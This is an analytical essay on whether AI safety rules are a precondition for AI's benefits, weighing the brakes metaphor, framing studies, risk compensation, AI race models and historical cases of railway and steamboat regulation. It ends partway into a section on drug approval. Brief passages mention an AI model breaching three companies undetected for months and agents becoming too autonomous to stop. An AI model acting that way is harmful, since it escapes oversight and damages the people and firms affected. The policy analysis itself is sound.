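# Framing AI safety measures as the precondition for AI's benefits

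## What does it mean to say that safety measures make AI's benefits possible?

The precondition argument is the claim that safety measures make the benefits of artificial intelligence (AI) attainable, so safety and progress are not opposed. These measures may be laws, tests that a developer runs before releasing a model, or a company's internal controls. Officials, advocates and companies use the argument to answer people who think every rule reduces innovation. They often compare safety measures to brakes, which let cars go fast. Whether the claim is true is a separate question from whether it persuades people. Persuasion also involves two separate effects, because a message about AI's benefits and risks could raise support for regulation while lowering concern about the risks. Dilution is a fall in concern caused by mentioning the benefits alongside the risks.

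### The brakes comparison

In July 2023 Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's chief science adviser, told a Fortune conference that regulation was "sort of like having brakes on a car". When it is well designed, she said, it "actually lets you go faster, once you know that you're in control". She was disagreeing with critics who argued that the United States should not burden its AI companies during a race with China. Her remarks appeared in Fortune's *The White House’s top A.I. official says regulation won’t give China advantages* (2023).

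A longer transcript of the exchange, in Fortune's *Insight from the UAE’s minister for A.I* (2023), shows how she reached this answer. She began with a joint statement in which four federal bodies, including the Federal Trade Commission and the Department of Justice, told companies that using AI would not excuse them from existing law. She then said that she saw no fundamental trade-off between regulation and innovation "if you get regulation right". Next she said that people felt both excitement and trepidation about AI, and that its full power would arrive only once they trusted it, before she finally turned to the brakes. Her short answer therefore contains a condition, that regulation is done right, and two separate mechanisms, trust and control.

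The image of brakes letting cars go faster is much older than AI policy. In *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942), the economist Joseph Schumpeter saw no paradox in saying that "motorcars are traveling faster than they otherwise would because they are provided with brakes". In that chapter, on monopolistic practices, he was defending the restraints that firms themselves place on competition, not measures to protect public safety.

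Schumpeter argued that when new products and technologies keep changing the market abruptly, a firm will invest in an expensive plant only if it can protect itself. He noted that most economists accept patents, temporary secrecy and long contracts as normal protection, and he thought the price policies and limits on output that they condemn did not differ in kind. At any single moment, a firm that limits output makes fewer goods than it could, but over decades the restraint may be what allowed it to build the plant at all. He extended the point to cartels in a depression, which he thought might in the end produce more growth than an uncontrolled rush full of catastrophes.

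Schumpeter's analogy illustrates the precondition argument but provides little evidence for it. In his case, a firm adopts the restraint to protect its own investment, and customers may pay for it in higher prices. An AI safety rule usually protects people other than the developer, and the state often imposes it. Schumpeter also granted that many restrictive practices harm long-run output, and thought it conceivable that an all-pervading cartel system "might sabotage all progress". He said that his argument was not a case against state regulation, which he called an extremely delicate problem. His position is close to Prabhakar's "if you get regulation right". The argument is easy to accept with that condition, but it leaves open which rules meet it.

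### Control, trust and survival

People who use the brakes comparison can mean at least three things by it, and the three need different facts to be true.

The control version is closest to the literal image, in which one can go faster if one can stop. At the same 2023 conference, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, described upcoming models that would act through a robot or on the internet, not just produce text. According to Fortune's *A tech editor, a VC, and a founder go bobsledding* (2023), he worried that such models might become too autonomous and hard to stop. By the same reasoning, a bank could give an AI agent more of its work if staff could halt the agent halfway through a task and undo what it had done.

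For that to hold, the safety measure has to provide a real ability to stop or correct the system, and a rule that only produces paperwork does not. Fear of losing control must also be what is holding the bank back. Suppose instead that a developer would release the agent anyway, brakes or no brakes. A rule that makes the developer add a stopping mechanism may then be well worth having, but it works by preventing crashes. It does not make that developer any faster. (How far the physics of braking supports the comparison is a separate problem.)

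The trust version of the claim is that people and firms adopt what they believe to be safe. Ron De Jesus, a privacy officer at the data-privacy company Transcend, argued it at length in Bloomberg Law's *We Need to Stop Pretending That AI Regulation Stifles Innovation* (2025). He reasoned that AI developers need data and that users who feel protected are more likely to contribute good data, so companies that neglect protection will run out of "fuel". He also credited privacy laws in Illinois, California and the European Union with reassuring the public and so spreading the use of wearable health devices, smart home assistants and digital identity checks. He gave no figures for that effect, and such laws create demand for the kind of work his employer does.

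The trust version depends on several conditions. Distrust must be keeping people away from AI, which is not obvious, since people use plenty of products they distrust. People must know that a rule exists and expect somebody to enforce it. Their trust must then lead them to use AI. The trust version also has a weakness that the control version lacks, because it depends on what people believe. A label that reassured people without making anything safer would raise adoption just as well, at least until something went wrong.

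Companies can also plan around the law if they trust it to stay clear and stable. Prabhakar, who had spent half her career in the private sector, said that as an executive she wanted clear regulation, though not rules that "change and twitch as fast as the technology moves". Clear, stable rules would help companies plan even if they did little for safety.

In the survival version, a catastrophe would destroy the benefits, so preventing it comes first. Amodei supplied the premise in 2023. He expected things to go really well, but he put the chance that AI would go wrong at perhaps 10 or 20%, and said it was incumbent on developers to prevent that. A little arithmetic shows what the argument then needs. Let *p* be the chance of a catastrophe that wipes out all of AI's benefits, and suppose that a safety measure lowers this chance to *q* but costs a share *c* of the benefits through delay and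 expense. Counting only the benefits, the measure pays for itself when

(1 − *q*)(1 − *c*) > 1 − *p*, which means *c* < (*p* − *q*) / (1 − *q*).

If the measure cut the chance from 20% to 10%, it would be worth giving up to about 11% of the benefits for it. If it cut the chance from 10% to 5%, the limit would be about 5%. These numbers only illustrate the reasoning, because Amodei did not say that "going wrong" meant losing everything. They also leave out the harm of the catastrophe itself, and counting it would raise the limit. The argument holds only if the danger is real and large, the measure reduces it, and the benefits given up stay under the limit.

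People who hold the survival version accept that safety measures slow AI down, but they think a slower route that reaches AI's benefits is better than a faster one that may not. They are accepting a trade-off they consider worthwhile, whereas the control and trust versions may involve no trade-off.

In a milder form of the survival version, the danger is a ban rather than a catastrophe. After a bad enough accident, the public would demand that governments shut the technology down. The Fortune podcast episode with Prabhakar's answer also includes a story about a ban from Omar Al Olama, the United Arab Emirates' minister of state for AI. He says the Middle East lost its technological lead because its rulers banned the printing press for 189 years. By his account, calligraphers feared for their jobs, religious scholars feared false copies of the Qur'an, and the sultan's advisers did not know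 what the press would do. He mentions no accident. If fear alone can lead to a ban, rules that prevent accidents are not enough to avert one. They would also have to calm the public, which leads back to the trust version.

### Trade-offs and lists

Al Olama told the story to make the opposite point from Prabhakar's. He thought it showed that a civilisation had lost its place through over-regulation. This is trade-off framing, in which more safety means less innovation, and vice versa. The same thinking shaped an American executive order in 2026. President Trump nearly issued a version in May with a ninety-day window for reviewing AI models, as Matthew Ferren recounts in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Assessing Trump’s Executive Order on AI Oversight*. Trump pulled it over concerns that so long a review would make American laboratories less competitive with China, and the order he signed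 on June 2 allowed thirty days.

Yet one commentator in the Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines of Trump’s new executive order on AI* praised the order for a reason that fits the precondition argument: its process for releasing models securely makes clear to developers what the government expects and spares them from having to invent their own procedures. The two readings do not contradict each other. A thirty-day review could help companies on balance even if a ninety-day review would hurt them. In that case, people who argue in general terms about whether safety helps or hinders innovation are arguing about the wrong thing.

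A third kind of message only lists benefits and risks. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI (Federal Register, 2023), which the Trump administration later revoked, contains both such a list and the precondition argument within a few lines. It opens with AI's "extraordinary potential for both promise and peril", then lists the good that responsible use might do and the harm that irresponsible use might do. The list alone doesn't establish how the benefits and risks are related, so a reader could conclude that they cancel out. The order then states that realizing the benefits "requires mitigating" the risks, which makes mitigation a precondition for the benefits.

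A paired message states both AI's benefits and its risks and asks for safety rules. A benefit-only or risk-only message states one side, with or without a call for rules. A paired message may also state that the rules are what make the benefits attainable. If it doesn't, a study of that message tests an argument similar to the precondition argument, not the precondition argument itself.

### How researchers test a message

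Political scientists would treat the brakes comparison as a frame, a way of presenting an issue that draws attention to some parts of it. Druckman (2001), in *The Implications of Framing Effects for Citizen Competence*, distinguishes two ways frames change opinions. One is equivalency framing, which describes the same facts in different words, such as calling food 97% fat-free or 3% fat. In a famous experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a disease that would kill 600 people, and 72% of respondents preferred a programme certain to save 200 over a gamble with the same average result. When they described the same choice in terms of deaths, 78% of another group took the gamble.

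Emphasis framing changes opinion by stressing one consideration over others. People tend to support government spending on the poor when a speaker presents it as a chance for poor people to get ahead, and to oppose it when the speaker talks about higher taxes. Both descriptions can be accurate at once. The brakes comparison works mostly this way, by drawing attention from the burdens of rules to what they allow. It also includes a causal claim that will be new to some listeners, so any effect could come partly from that new reason rather than from emphasis.

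*Real, but Limited* (Amsalem and Zoizner, 2020) pooled 138 political experiments and found that framing had medium-sized effects on attitudes and emotions but negligible effects on behaviour. The effects on opinion were small in the more realistic studies, where people met competing frames. Anyone who hears that AI rules are like brakes will probably also hear that they hold the country back, so the small effects are the better guide to how much this framing would change opinions. The brake metaphor might help a little. *Metaphorical framing in political discourse through words vs. concepts* (Brugman, Burgers and Vis, 2019) pooled 91 results covering 34,783 people and found that metaphorical frames influenced beliefs and attitudes more than literal ones did. The difference was larger when the metaphor structured the message's reasoning than when it appeared only in the wording.

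A message test is any study that shows people a message and measures their reaction to it, or their views afterwards. In a dial test, people continuously turn a dial or move a slider as they listen, up when they like what they hear and down when they do not. The resulting curve shows which sentences the audience liked or disliked. The considered score is the rating people give after the message ends. It can differ from the curve because people may like a line when they hear it but find it weak a minute later.

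A randomised survey experiment measures people's views instead of their reactions to a message. Researchers randomly assign people to see the message, something else, or nothing, and then ask everyone the same questions. Because random assignment makes the groups alike, a difference in their answers shows the effect of the message. If 62% of those who read the brakes comparison supported mandatory safety tests, against 57% of those who read an unrelated text, the effect would be five percentage points, even if nobody in the study noticed a change of mind.

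Such an experiment needs a different comparison group for each question. To find out whether a paired message raises support for regulation, researchers need a group that saw no message about AI. To find out whether mentioning benefits dilutes the risk message, they need a group that saw only the risk message, and they have to ask participants about concern as well as policy. To isolate the effect of the precondition argument, they need a third group that reads the same benefits, risks and call for rules, but not the claim that the benefits depend on the rules.

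A conjoint experiment shows people two proposals side by side and asks which they prefer. Two AI bills might differ in who enforces them, what tests they demand and how long they delay a release, and a computer sets each feature at random. Over thousands of choices, researchers can work out how much each feature raises or lowers the chance that people pick a proposal. They can use this method to learn what people want from a law, but it tests messages only if the wording or the stated reason for the law also varies.

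Many polls simply ask people whether an argument makes them more or less likely to support something. *Asking About Attitude Change* (Graham and Coppock, 2021) shows why the answers mislead. In 2017 a polling firm asked 575 registered voters in Alabama how allegations of sexual misconduct against the Senate candidate Roy Moore had affected their support for him, and 29% said the allegations made them *more* likely to support him. Graham and Coppock think these voters meant that they supported him anyway, not that the allegations had increased their support. Similarly, someone who has always wanted AI regulation may say that the brakes comparison makes them more likely to want it.

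Graham and Coppock suggest asking people for their present view and then for the view they would have held without the information. When they asked 4,034 Americans in this way about the Ukraine revelations and the impeachment of Donald Trump, 72% reported no change, and the average shift was 0.16 on a seven-point scale. People can also misjudge what they would have thought, so Graham and Coppock used randomised experiments as their benchmark. The usual "more or less likely" question gave the wrong direction of effect far more often than their version did, and this still holds after the four corrections in the *Errata on Graham and Coppock (2021)*.

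Asking people to rate how persuasive a message is has a different problem. A campaign needs to know which message changes more minds, and the ratings may not show this. When researchers compared 151 pairs of messages, the one with the higher average rating was more effective in 58% of pairs, which is not significantly different from chance. *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages* pools 40 results and finds a correlation of .41 between ratings and attitudes, after correction for measurement error. The paper treats this as support for using ratings to choose between messages, but the correlation is across people. Supporters of AI regulation will tend to rate any message in favour of it highly and opponents will tend to rate it low, so ratings and attitudes will be correlated whichever message they read.

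## Do brakes let cars go faster, and does the comparison fit AI?

For a careful driver, better brakes really do allow more speed. Britain's Highway Code, in the version that Cheshire Fire's *Stopping distances* gives, tells drivers to choose a speed at which they can stop well within the distance they can see to be clear. A car covers some ground before the driver reacts and more while the brakes work, so the rule amounts to this:

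speed × reaction time + speed² / (2 × deceleration) ≤ distance the driver can see

Suppose a driver can see 60 metres ahead and takes one second to react. With almost no brakes, so that the car loses only 0.5 metres per second of speed every second (0.5 m/s²), the highest safe speed is about 26 km/h. Moderate brakes (4 m/s²) raise it to 66 km/h, and strong ones (8 m/s²) to 86 km/h. At 86 km/h, or 24 metres a second, the car travels 24 metres before the driver reacts and another 36 during braking, which adds up to the 60 metres the driver can see.

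Sight and reaction time matter as much as the brakes do:

| Sight | Reaction time | Deceleration | Highest safe speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 1 s | 4 m/s² | 66 km/h |
| 60 m | 1 s | 8 m/s² | 86 km/h |
| 60 m | 2 s | 8 m/s² | 68 km/h |
| 30 m | 1 s | 8 m/s² | 55 km/h |
| 60 m | 10 s | 4 m/s² | 20 km/h |
| 60 m | 10 s | 8 m/s² | 21 km/h |

An extra second of reaction time cancels nearly all the speed that the strong brakes added, and fog that halves the view cancels even more. If the driver needs ten seconds to react, doubling the brakes' power adds less than 1 km/h to the safe speed. A reaction time of one second is optimistic. According to *New figures show Highway Code falls short on stopping distances*, by the British road-safety charity Brake, the average driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, while the Code assumes 0.67. At 1.5 seconds, the driver with strong brakes should go no faster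 than about 76 km/h.

The formula sets a ceiling only for drivers who want to be able to stop. Better brakes make the others safer but no faster.

### Sight, reaction time and stopping power in AI

For AI, sight corresponds to foreseeing a system's dangerous capabilities before it has them or before people start using it. Reaction time is how long harm continues before anyone detects it. Deceleration is the ability to halt a system, undo what it did or withdraw it. Speed can mean how quickly developers make models more capable, or how much work they give to existing models.

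With AI, the sight distance is short at present, and testing may not extend it much. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argued that nobody can list in advance every task, tool and setting a model will meet, because some of the tools do not exist when it is tested. It proposed that regulators rely on continuous evaluation of systems in real use instead of a single certificate before release. In the formula, that means accepting a short sight distance and trying to shorten the reaction time.

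A developer's reaction time can be very long. flyingpenguin's *No Brakes, No Speed*, a blog post by a lecturer on computer ethics, recounts that an Anthropic model breached three companies undetected for months, until a competitor disclosed a breach of its own, which prompted Anthropic to look. A developer in that position is like the driver who needs ten seconds to react, and a switch that stops the model instantly would help little until someone noticed the problem.

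A developer's ability to stop a model depends on how it released the model. A company can withdraw a model that runs only on its own servers, but it cannot recall copies that people have downloaded. The brakes on a downloadable model are about as weak as the 0.5 m/s² brakes in the example, so the developer has to compensate with better foresight or more caution before release.

A paused AI company may also remain dangerous, unlike a stopped car. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that each choose how fast to raise their capability, while a safety threshold, such as the state of alignment research, rises at a fixed, slower rate. Danger begins when the leading firm's capability passes the threshold, and it continues during a pause until the threshold catches up. The firm could also end the danger by taking the system out of use, but the model does not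 consider this option.

Fudenberg and Koh's model also contains a simple version of the precondition argument. A firm that keeps its capability at the threshold runs no risk, so faster safety research lets the firm safely advance faster.

### What drivers do with better brakes

A driver who gets the strong brakes can stay at 66 km/h and be safer, or use the whole gain to speed up to 86 km/h. Suppose something appears 40 metres ahead. At 66 km/h the car stops with about a metre to spare, but at 86 km/h it hits the obstacle at about 64 km/h. If the driver has no time to brake, the faster car hits with about 73% more energy, because energy rises with the square of speed.

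Road-safety researchers use the term risk compensation for people taking more risk because a safety device has made an activity safer. Hedlund, in a lecture on injury prevention, described it as the theory that people "use up" the additional safety through riskier actions. People usually raise it as an objection to safety rules, but the brakes comparison depends on it. If drivers never responded to better brakes by speeding up, brakes would not make cars go faster. Anyone who promises that safety measures will speed AI up is therefore promising that developers will use up some of the added safety, and cannot count all of it as a reduction in risk.

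People have long disputed how much drivers respond to safer cars by taking more risks. Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* recounts that in 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman studied American rules from the 1960s requiring seat belts, padded instrument panels, dual braking systems and other features. He was most confident in his finding, quoted in the Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023), that regulation "has not affected the highway death rate". He concluded that extra deaths among people outside the cars had cancelled out the lives saved inside them.

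Few later researchers found such a complete offset. *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (Robertson, 1977) cited several studies in which belts and safer designs had substantially reduced deaths among people in cars. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found little or no offsetting. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) did find some, but the engineering benefits appeared to be much larger. In *Buckle up or slow down?*, Chirinko and Harper (1993) considered the effect important, though their estimate was imprecise. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) found that wearing seat belts reduced deaths, though by less than the government had estimated, and found no significant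 evidence that belts made people drive carelessly.

Belts and padding only help once a crash has begun, though, and drivers may barely notice them. Anti-lock brakes are a closer test. They keep the wheels from locking, so the driver can steer while braking hard. On a test track they work very well, especially on wet surfaces.

In Munich, researchers randomly assigned taxi drivers to cabs with or without anti-lock brakes and collected accident data from 1981 to 1983. The two groups had about the same overall crash rate but different kinds of crash. *Improved safety through improved technical measures*, which reports the project, identified six ways drivers compensated, including paying less attention because they felt safer. Random assignment makes this better evidence than most of the literature, in which cautious people may have bought the safer cars, but the study covered only taxi drivers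 in one city.

A later American study reached a similar conclusion on weaker evidence. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006), in *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data*, followed 1,307 drivers in Washington State from 1992 to 1996 and found that neither airbags nor anti-lock brakes had a significant effect on collisions or injuries. They inferred that drivers had traded the added safety for quicker trips. But they had no data on driving speeds, and their sample contained only 16 accidents with an evident injury or worse. Their best estimate was that airbags cut such injuries by about 20%, with a standard error of 25%, so the data are consistent with both a large benefit and none.

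In the largest evaluation, *The Long-Term Effect of ABS in Passenger Cars and LTVs*, Kahane and Dang (2009) used American crash records from 1995 to 2007. They found that anti-lock brakes made almost no difference to the number of fatal crashes, but that cars with them had 6% fewer crashes overall. Fatal collisions with pedestrians, cyclists or animals fell by 13%, while fatal crashes in which the car left the road rose by 9%. Kahane and Dang could not explain the rise, which might come from risk compensation or from something else about how people steer and brake in an emergency. The increase had been about 28% in the early 1990s, before safety campaigns had taught many drivers to use the new brakes by keeping the pedal pressed down.

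Drivers offset some of the safety gain from better brakes by taking more risks. With anti-lock brakes they may have offset much of it, at least as measured by deaths, but they do not usually offset all of it. This supports a modest version of the comparison, in which good brakes let drivers go a little faster while still making them a little safer.

### Rivals, bystanders and crashes nobody survives

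Most of those drivers were trying to get somewhere. Racing drivers are closer to AI developers because they are trying to beat each other. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* studied Formula One and estimated that drivers became more reckless as their cars became safer, and that the safety changes of 1963 to 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average.

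Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, modelled the same problem for three AI companies competing for a commercial prize. The model covers the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at one company ruins all three, but each company counts only a third of the danger its own speed adds, while keeping the whole advantage of arriving early. In the main scenario, the racing companies get through the period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A shared rule that maximised their joint profits would lengthen the period to 69 months and cut the chance to 6%. Gan took the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, rather than estimating it. If racing carries a 25% chance instead, the shared rule cuts it to about 4%.

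Better brakes make everyone in this model both faster and safer. If safety research became a quarter more productive and the racing companies kept the same speed, Gan found that the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. But the companies respond by raising the share of their computing power that they devote to capability research from 50% to 61%, so the chance falls only to 66%. Across all the improvements Gan tried, including this one, the racing companies' extra speed cancelled between 26% and 34% of the reduction in risk. Companies under a common rule speed up too, from 0.06% to 0.22% of their computing power, and their risk still falls, from 5.8% to 4.9%. The precondition argument holds in both cases, but in the race, better brakes make a very dangerous situation only slightly less dangerous.

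Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance* describes an older model by Robert Trager and colleagues in which a breakthrough makes AI systems safer at any given level of performance, but competing companies can then raise performance until the systems are as risky as before. If the companies have already reached the highest performance the technology permits, the breakthrough only makes their systems safer. Better brakes would then most benefit careless developers, who are already at that limit and so would not go any faster.

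Fudenberg and Koh found that, in theory, two profit-seeking firms will hold back without any government telling them to if disaster is likely enough. At intermediate levels of danger, they may race or hold back, depending on what each expects the other to do. Faster safety research makes restraint easier to sustain, but firms may still race even when safety advances almost as fast as they can. Restraint becomes harder if a firm can hide its progress, because it can build a lead before its rival notices. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), firms that face a high risk of disaster would want to stop if and only if their rivals did.

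These results assume that firms respond sensibly to danger, but people in one experiment did not reliably do so. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people race each other in a game. In each round, a player chose safe development, which moved them one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. Unsafe choices raised the player's own chance of a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. Players facing 90% chose the unsafe option about as often as players facing 60%. Their rival's behaviour mattered more, as players were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their rival had done so and when they were falling behind. These patterns come from exploratory analysis, and volunteers in a short game are very different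 from a company's board. Still, the players bore the whole risk themselves, which should have made them more careful than a developer who shares it with everyone else.

Another difficulty is that a driver who speeds up endangers pedestrians as well as himself. Neither the race nor the common rule in Gan's model counts harm to anyone outside the industry, so even companies that coordinated perfectly would go faster than the public might want. *Positive Externalities from Active Car Safety Systems* concluded from German accident data that anti-lock brakes and electronic stability control also reduce the harm when another driver causes the accident. Car buyers likewise have little reason to pay for other people's protection, so too few would choose these systems in an unregulated market. This is a reason to make the systems compulsory whether or not they let anyone go faster.

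Cars also became safer because people survived enough crashes to learn from them. Kahane and Dang could correct earlier findings about anti-lock brakes because they had thirteen years of crash records. An AI company can learn in the same way from an agent that deletes the wrong files, but not from a catastrophe that ends the industry or kills most of the people who might have studied it. For such dangers, the developer has to rely on foresight, the weakest of the three terms.

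An AI developer who slows down may learn how to reduce the danger ahead, an advantage that a driver waiting in fog doesn't have. In Gan's main scenario, a year of safety research cuts the danger at every later stage to about 36% of what it would have been. Without that learning, a slower company would only be exposed to the danger for longer, so the racing companies would not choose to slow down, and the common rule would not require them to.

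### Which safety measures are brakes?

People often use the brakes comparison to defend AI rules in general, but most rules for cars are not like brakes. The driver operates the brake, whereas other people impose speed limits, licences and inspections, each of which affects speed differently.

| Car rule | What it does | Similar AI measures |
|---|---|---|
| Brake | Lets the driver stop | Controls that halt an agent or undo its actions; the ability to withdraw a model |
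| Inspection | Has someone else check that the car is safe | Independent audits and safety tests |
| Licence | Keeps people off the road until an authority approves them | Government approval before a company trains or releases a model |
| Speed limit | Caps everyone's speed, however good their brakes | A common cap on capability research; waiting periods |
| Red flag law | Ties the vehicle to a person's walking pace | A rule that a person must approve every action an agent takes |

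Inspections fit the comparison fairly well, because a driver who cannot trust the brakes has to go slowly. flyingpenguin makes this case for AI. Its author wants independent inspectors to certify every AI agent's containment and monitoring before it runs, and he objects to being grouped with people who want to slow AI down. Without a shared certificate, he argues, each customer has to do its own audit, and together those audits take longer than one inspection. His proposal is also a licence, since an agent could not run without a certificate.

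In September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is mostly a promise of inspections. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, note that its commitments are voluntary and that "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI. The companies agreed to monitor their models, have an internal team check that the controls work, hire an outside auditor and have a board committee oversee the results. None of the commitments concerns speed. Gan concludes that the Accord could reduce risk but would not slow the race. He tested a generous version in which every company raised the share of its computing power devoted to safety from 5% to 25%. The companies then raced faster, but the chance of catastrophe still fell from 75% to about 54%.

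In Gan's model, one company that adopts a speed limit alone achieves only 27% of the reduction that a limit binding everyone would, because its rivals slow down only partly. The brakes comparison does little to defend a universal limit, because the limit is meant to slow everyone down. An advocate can still defend it with the survival version of the precondition argument, which accepts the delay.

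Some measures belong in two rows of the table. For example, the thirty-day review in Trump's June 2026 order works as an inspection if officials use the time to find faults, but is only a short waiting period if they do not.

Opponents of AI regulation also draw comparisons with cars. Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865 limited self-propelled vehicles to 4 miles an hour in the country and 2 in towns, and required a person with a red flag to walk ahead of them. *Can AI Regulation Really Make Us Safe(r)?* (2024), a post from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, uses rules of this kind as a warning about AI. It argues that regulators treated the car like a runaway horse, even though a trained driver had more control over a car than over a horse. It says the rules delayed the car's main benefit and gave bystanders a false sense of security, because people warned by a flag did not need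 to learn how to behave around fast traffic.

The criticism of the law is fair, as the stopping-distance formula shows. A person walking ahead gives other road users more time to react, but also holds the vehicle to walking pace even if its brakes improve or its driver can see further. Parliament had written the Act for heavy steam engines, two decades before the petrol car, and was slow to revise it. It dropped the flag in 1878 but kept the walker until 1896, when it exempted light vehicles and let them travel at up to 14 miles an hour. Requiring a person to approve each step an AI agent takes could go wrong in the same way. The requirement may be sensible while nobody can predict what the agent will do next, but keeping it after monitoring and shutdown controls had become reliable would waste most of the agent's speed.

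## Have safety rules brought benefits sooner in practice?

In 1893 the US Congress ordered railway companies to fit better brakes, so American railways are the most literal test of the brakes comparison. The rules for steamboats, medicines and nuclear power were more like most proposed AI rules, because officials inspected or approved the technology itself.

### Railway brakes

On American freight trains in the 1880s, brakemen rode on the cars to set the brakes by hand and stepped between moving cars to couple them. Aldrich's *History of Workplace Safety in the United States, 1880-1970* reports that about 8.5 of every thousand American trainmen died at work in 1889, compared with 4.3 in Britain. George Westinghouse's air brake let the engineer stop the whole train from the locomotive. Compressed air in a pipe along the train kept the brakes off. When the engineer let air out, or the train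 broke in two, the pressure fell and the brakes came on in every car.

*Air Brakes for Freight Trains* (Usselman, 1984) reports that railways had nearly finished putting air brakes on passenger trains by 1877, without any federal law requiring it. Yet in 1889 fewer than 8% of freight cars had them. Railways exchanged freight cars, so a company that paid for brakes on its own cars would often be pulling other companies' cars that lacked them. The early brake also worked badly on long trains, because the pressure fell at the front well before it fell at the rear. Westinghouse fixed this in 1887 with a wider pipe and a new valve.

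Congress then passed *An act to promote the safety of employees and travelers upon railroads*, which gave railroads until 1898 to fit power brakes and automatic couplers. The government postponed the deadline to 1900 because, according to the Federal Railroad Administration's *Milestones Safety*, railroads in a depression could not afford to take unequipped cars out of service. Under 12% of cars and locomotives had train brakes in 1889, and over 98% had them in 1910, according to *Use Of Air Or Train Brakes*.

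The law probably caused only part of that rise. Notes on a Stanford University website show that the Northern Pacific, which crossed mountains, already had air brakes on 75 to 80% of its freight cars by 1891. Aldrich says that railways began installing the new equipment after 1888 and that the law sped them up. Usselman stresses that most companies acted only after they found ways to agree on common equipment. However, freight brakes spread more slowly in Europe, where governments did not require them.

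Between 1889 and 1901, deaths from coupling fell from 1.73 to 0.78 per thousand American trainmen, and deaths from falling off cars or hitting overhead obstructions fell from 3.25 to 2.03. The new equipment was meant to remove these dangers, so it probably caused much of the decline. But deaths from other causes rose, and the total fell only from 8.5 to 7.4.

The brakes did less for speed. Trains in 1910 were much heavier than those of twenty years before, but hardly faster. Usselman discusses the economist Albert Fishlow, who calculated what it would have cost to run the railways of 1910 with older equipment. Fishlow generously assumed that trains would have been a third slower with hand brakes and manual couplers, and still found that railway rates would have been only about 3% higher. Steel rails, which no law had required, saved about six times as much.

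Higher speed was worth little because freight cars spent most of their time standing in yards. Faster trains also burned more fuel and could not pull as much. Usselman thinks Fishlow may be right in hindsight but adds that managers at the time did not know how the brakes would affect their costs. Fishlow acknowledged that the longer trains of later decades may have needed better brakes. Up to 1910, though, the main benefit was fewer deaths, because weak brakes were not the main limit on freight service.

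### Steamboat boilers

Steamboat travel in the United States grew rapidly while the boats were still dangerous. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) estimates that passengers travelled about 31 million miles by steamboat on the rivers of the American West in 1825 and 1.1 billion in 1850. From 1816 to 1848, exploding boilers killed some 3,270 people across the country. This is some evidence against the trust version of the precondition argument, which holds that fear keeps people away from a technology until rules reassure them.

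Congress passed two steamboat inspection laws. Under the first, in 1838, an inspector's only pay for the work was $5 a visit from the boat's owner, and the law did not specify what to check. Langlois and colleagues found no effect on explosions. The second, in 1852, created a federal inspection service. Once a year, its inspectors tested whether each boiler could hold water at one and a half times its working pressure. They also licensed engineers and pilots, and every boat had to carry a safety valve in a locked case so that the crew could not tamper with it.

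Boiler explosions had already been falling for decades relative to traffic. After allowing for that trend and for the age and crowding of the boats, Langlois and colleagues found a further drop after 1852, which works out at about 65%. They also projected the old trend forward, which gave 9.5 explosions per billion person-miles in 1853 and 3.7 in 1860. The actual figure was 2.2 in both years. If the projection is right, the law made boilers as safe in 1853 as they would otherwise have become some time after 1860.

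That is fairly good evidence for a historical case, though it covers one industry and only eight years under the law. When the researchers ran the same test as if the law had begun in 1848 or 1850, they found no effect, as they should if the law caused the drop. But other things improved at about the same time. Boats were adopting a pump that kept water flowing to the boiler while they were docked, and in 1849 the government printed 10,000 copies of a report on why boilers explode. Langlois and colleagues suspect that federal research may have saved more lives than federal rules did.

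They did not test whether safer boilers attracted more passengers, but their traffic figures show no sign of it. Passenger-miles grew about 10% a year in the eight years before the law and about 4% a year in the eight years after. Competition from railways could explain the slowdown, so the law may have had no effect on traffic.

Some owners wanted the second law. Western owners wanted the government to pay for inspections, and many supported licensing engineers. Langlois and colleagues suggest that licensing may have freed owners from pressure to hire unqualified engineers because their competitors did. Such a rule helps careful companies even if passengers never notice it.

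Some of the law worked less well. Under the Act, the Treasury introduced a patented safety guard that became controversial among engineers, according to Bernhardt's *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (2008). Steam power also spread on land with much less supervision, and factories kept using it despite explosions. *State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain* describes how explosions there led to inquiries and demands for action but not to regular state inspection of land boilers. In the United States, 170 boilers exploded in 1880, most often in sawmills and other woodworking plants, and killed 259 people, according to Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere*.

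### Approval of medicines

Unlike steamboats, which were already carrying passengers when they were inspected, new medicines can't be sold until a regulator approves them. Since 1962, American law has required companies to prove that a new drug is both safe and effective. When the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews the evidence, it can mistakenly approve a bad drug or keep a good one from patients. A stricter standard makes the first mistake rarer and the second more common.

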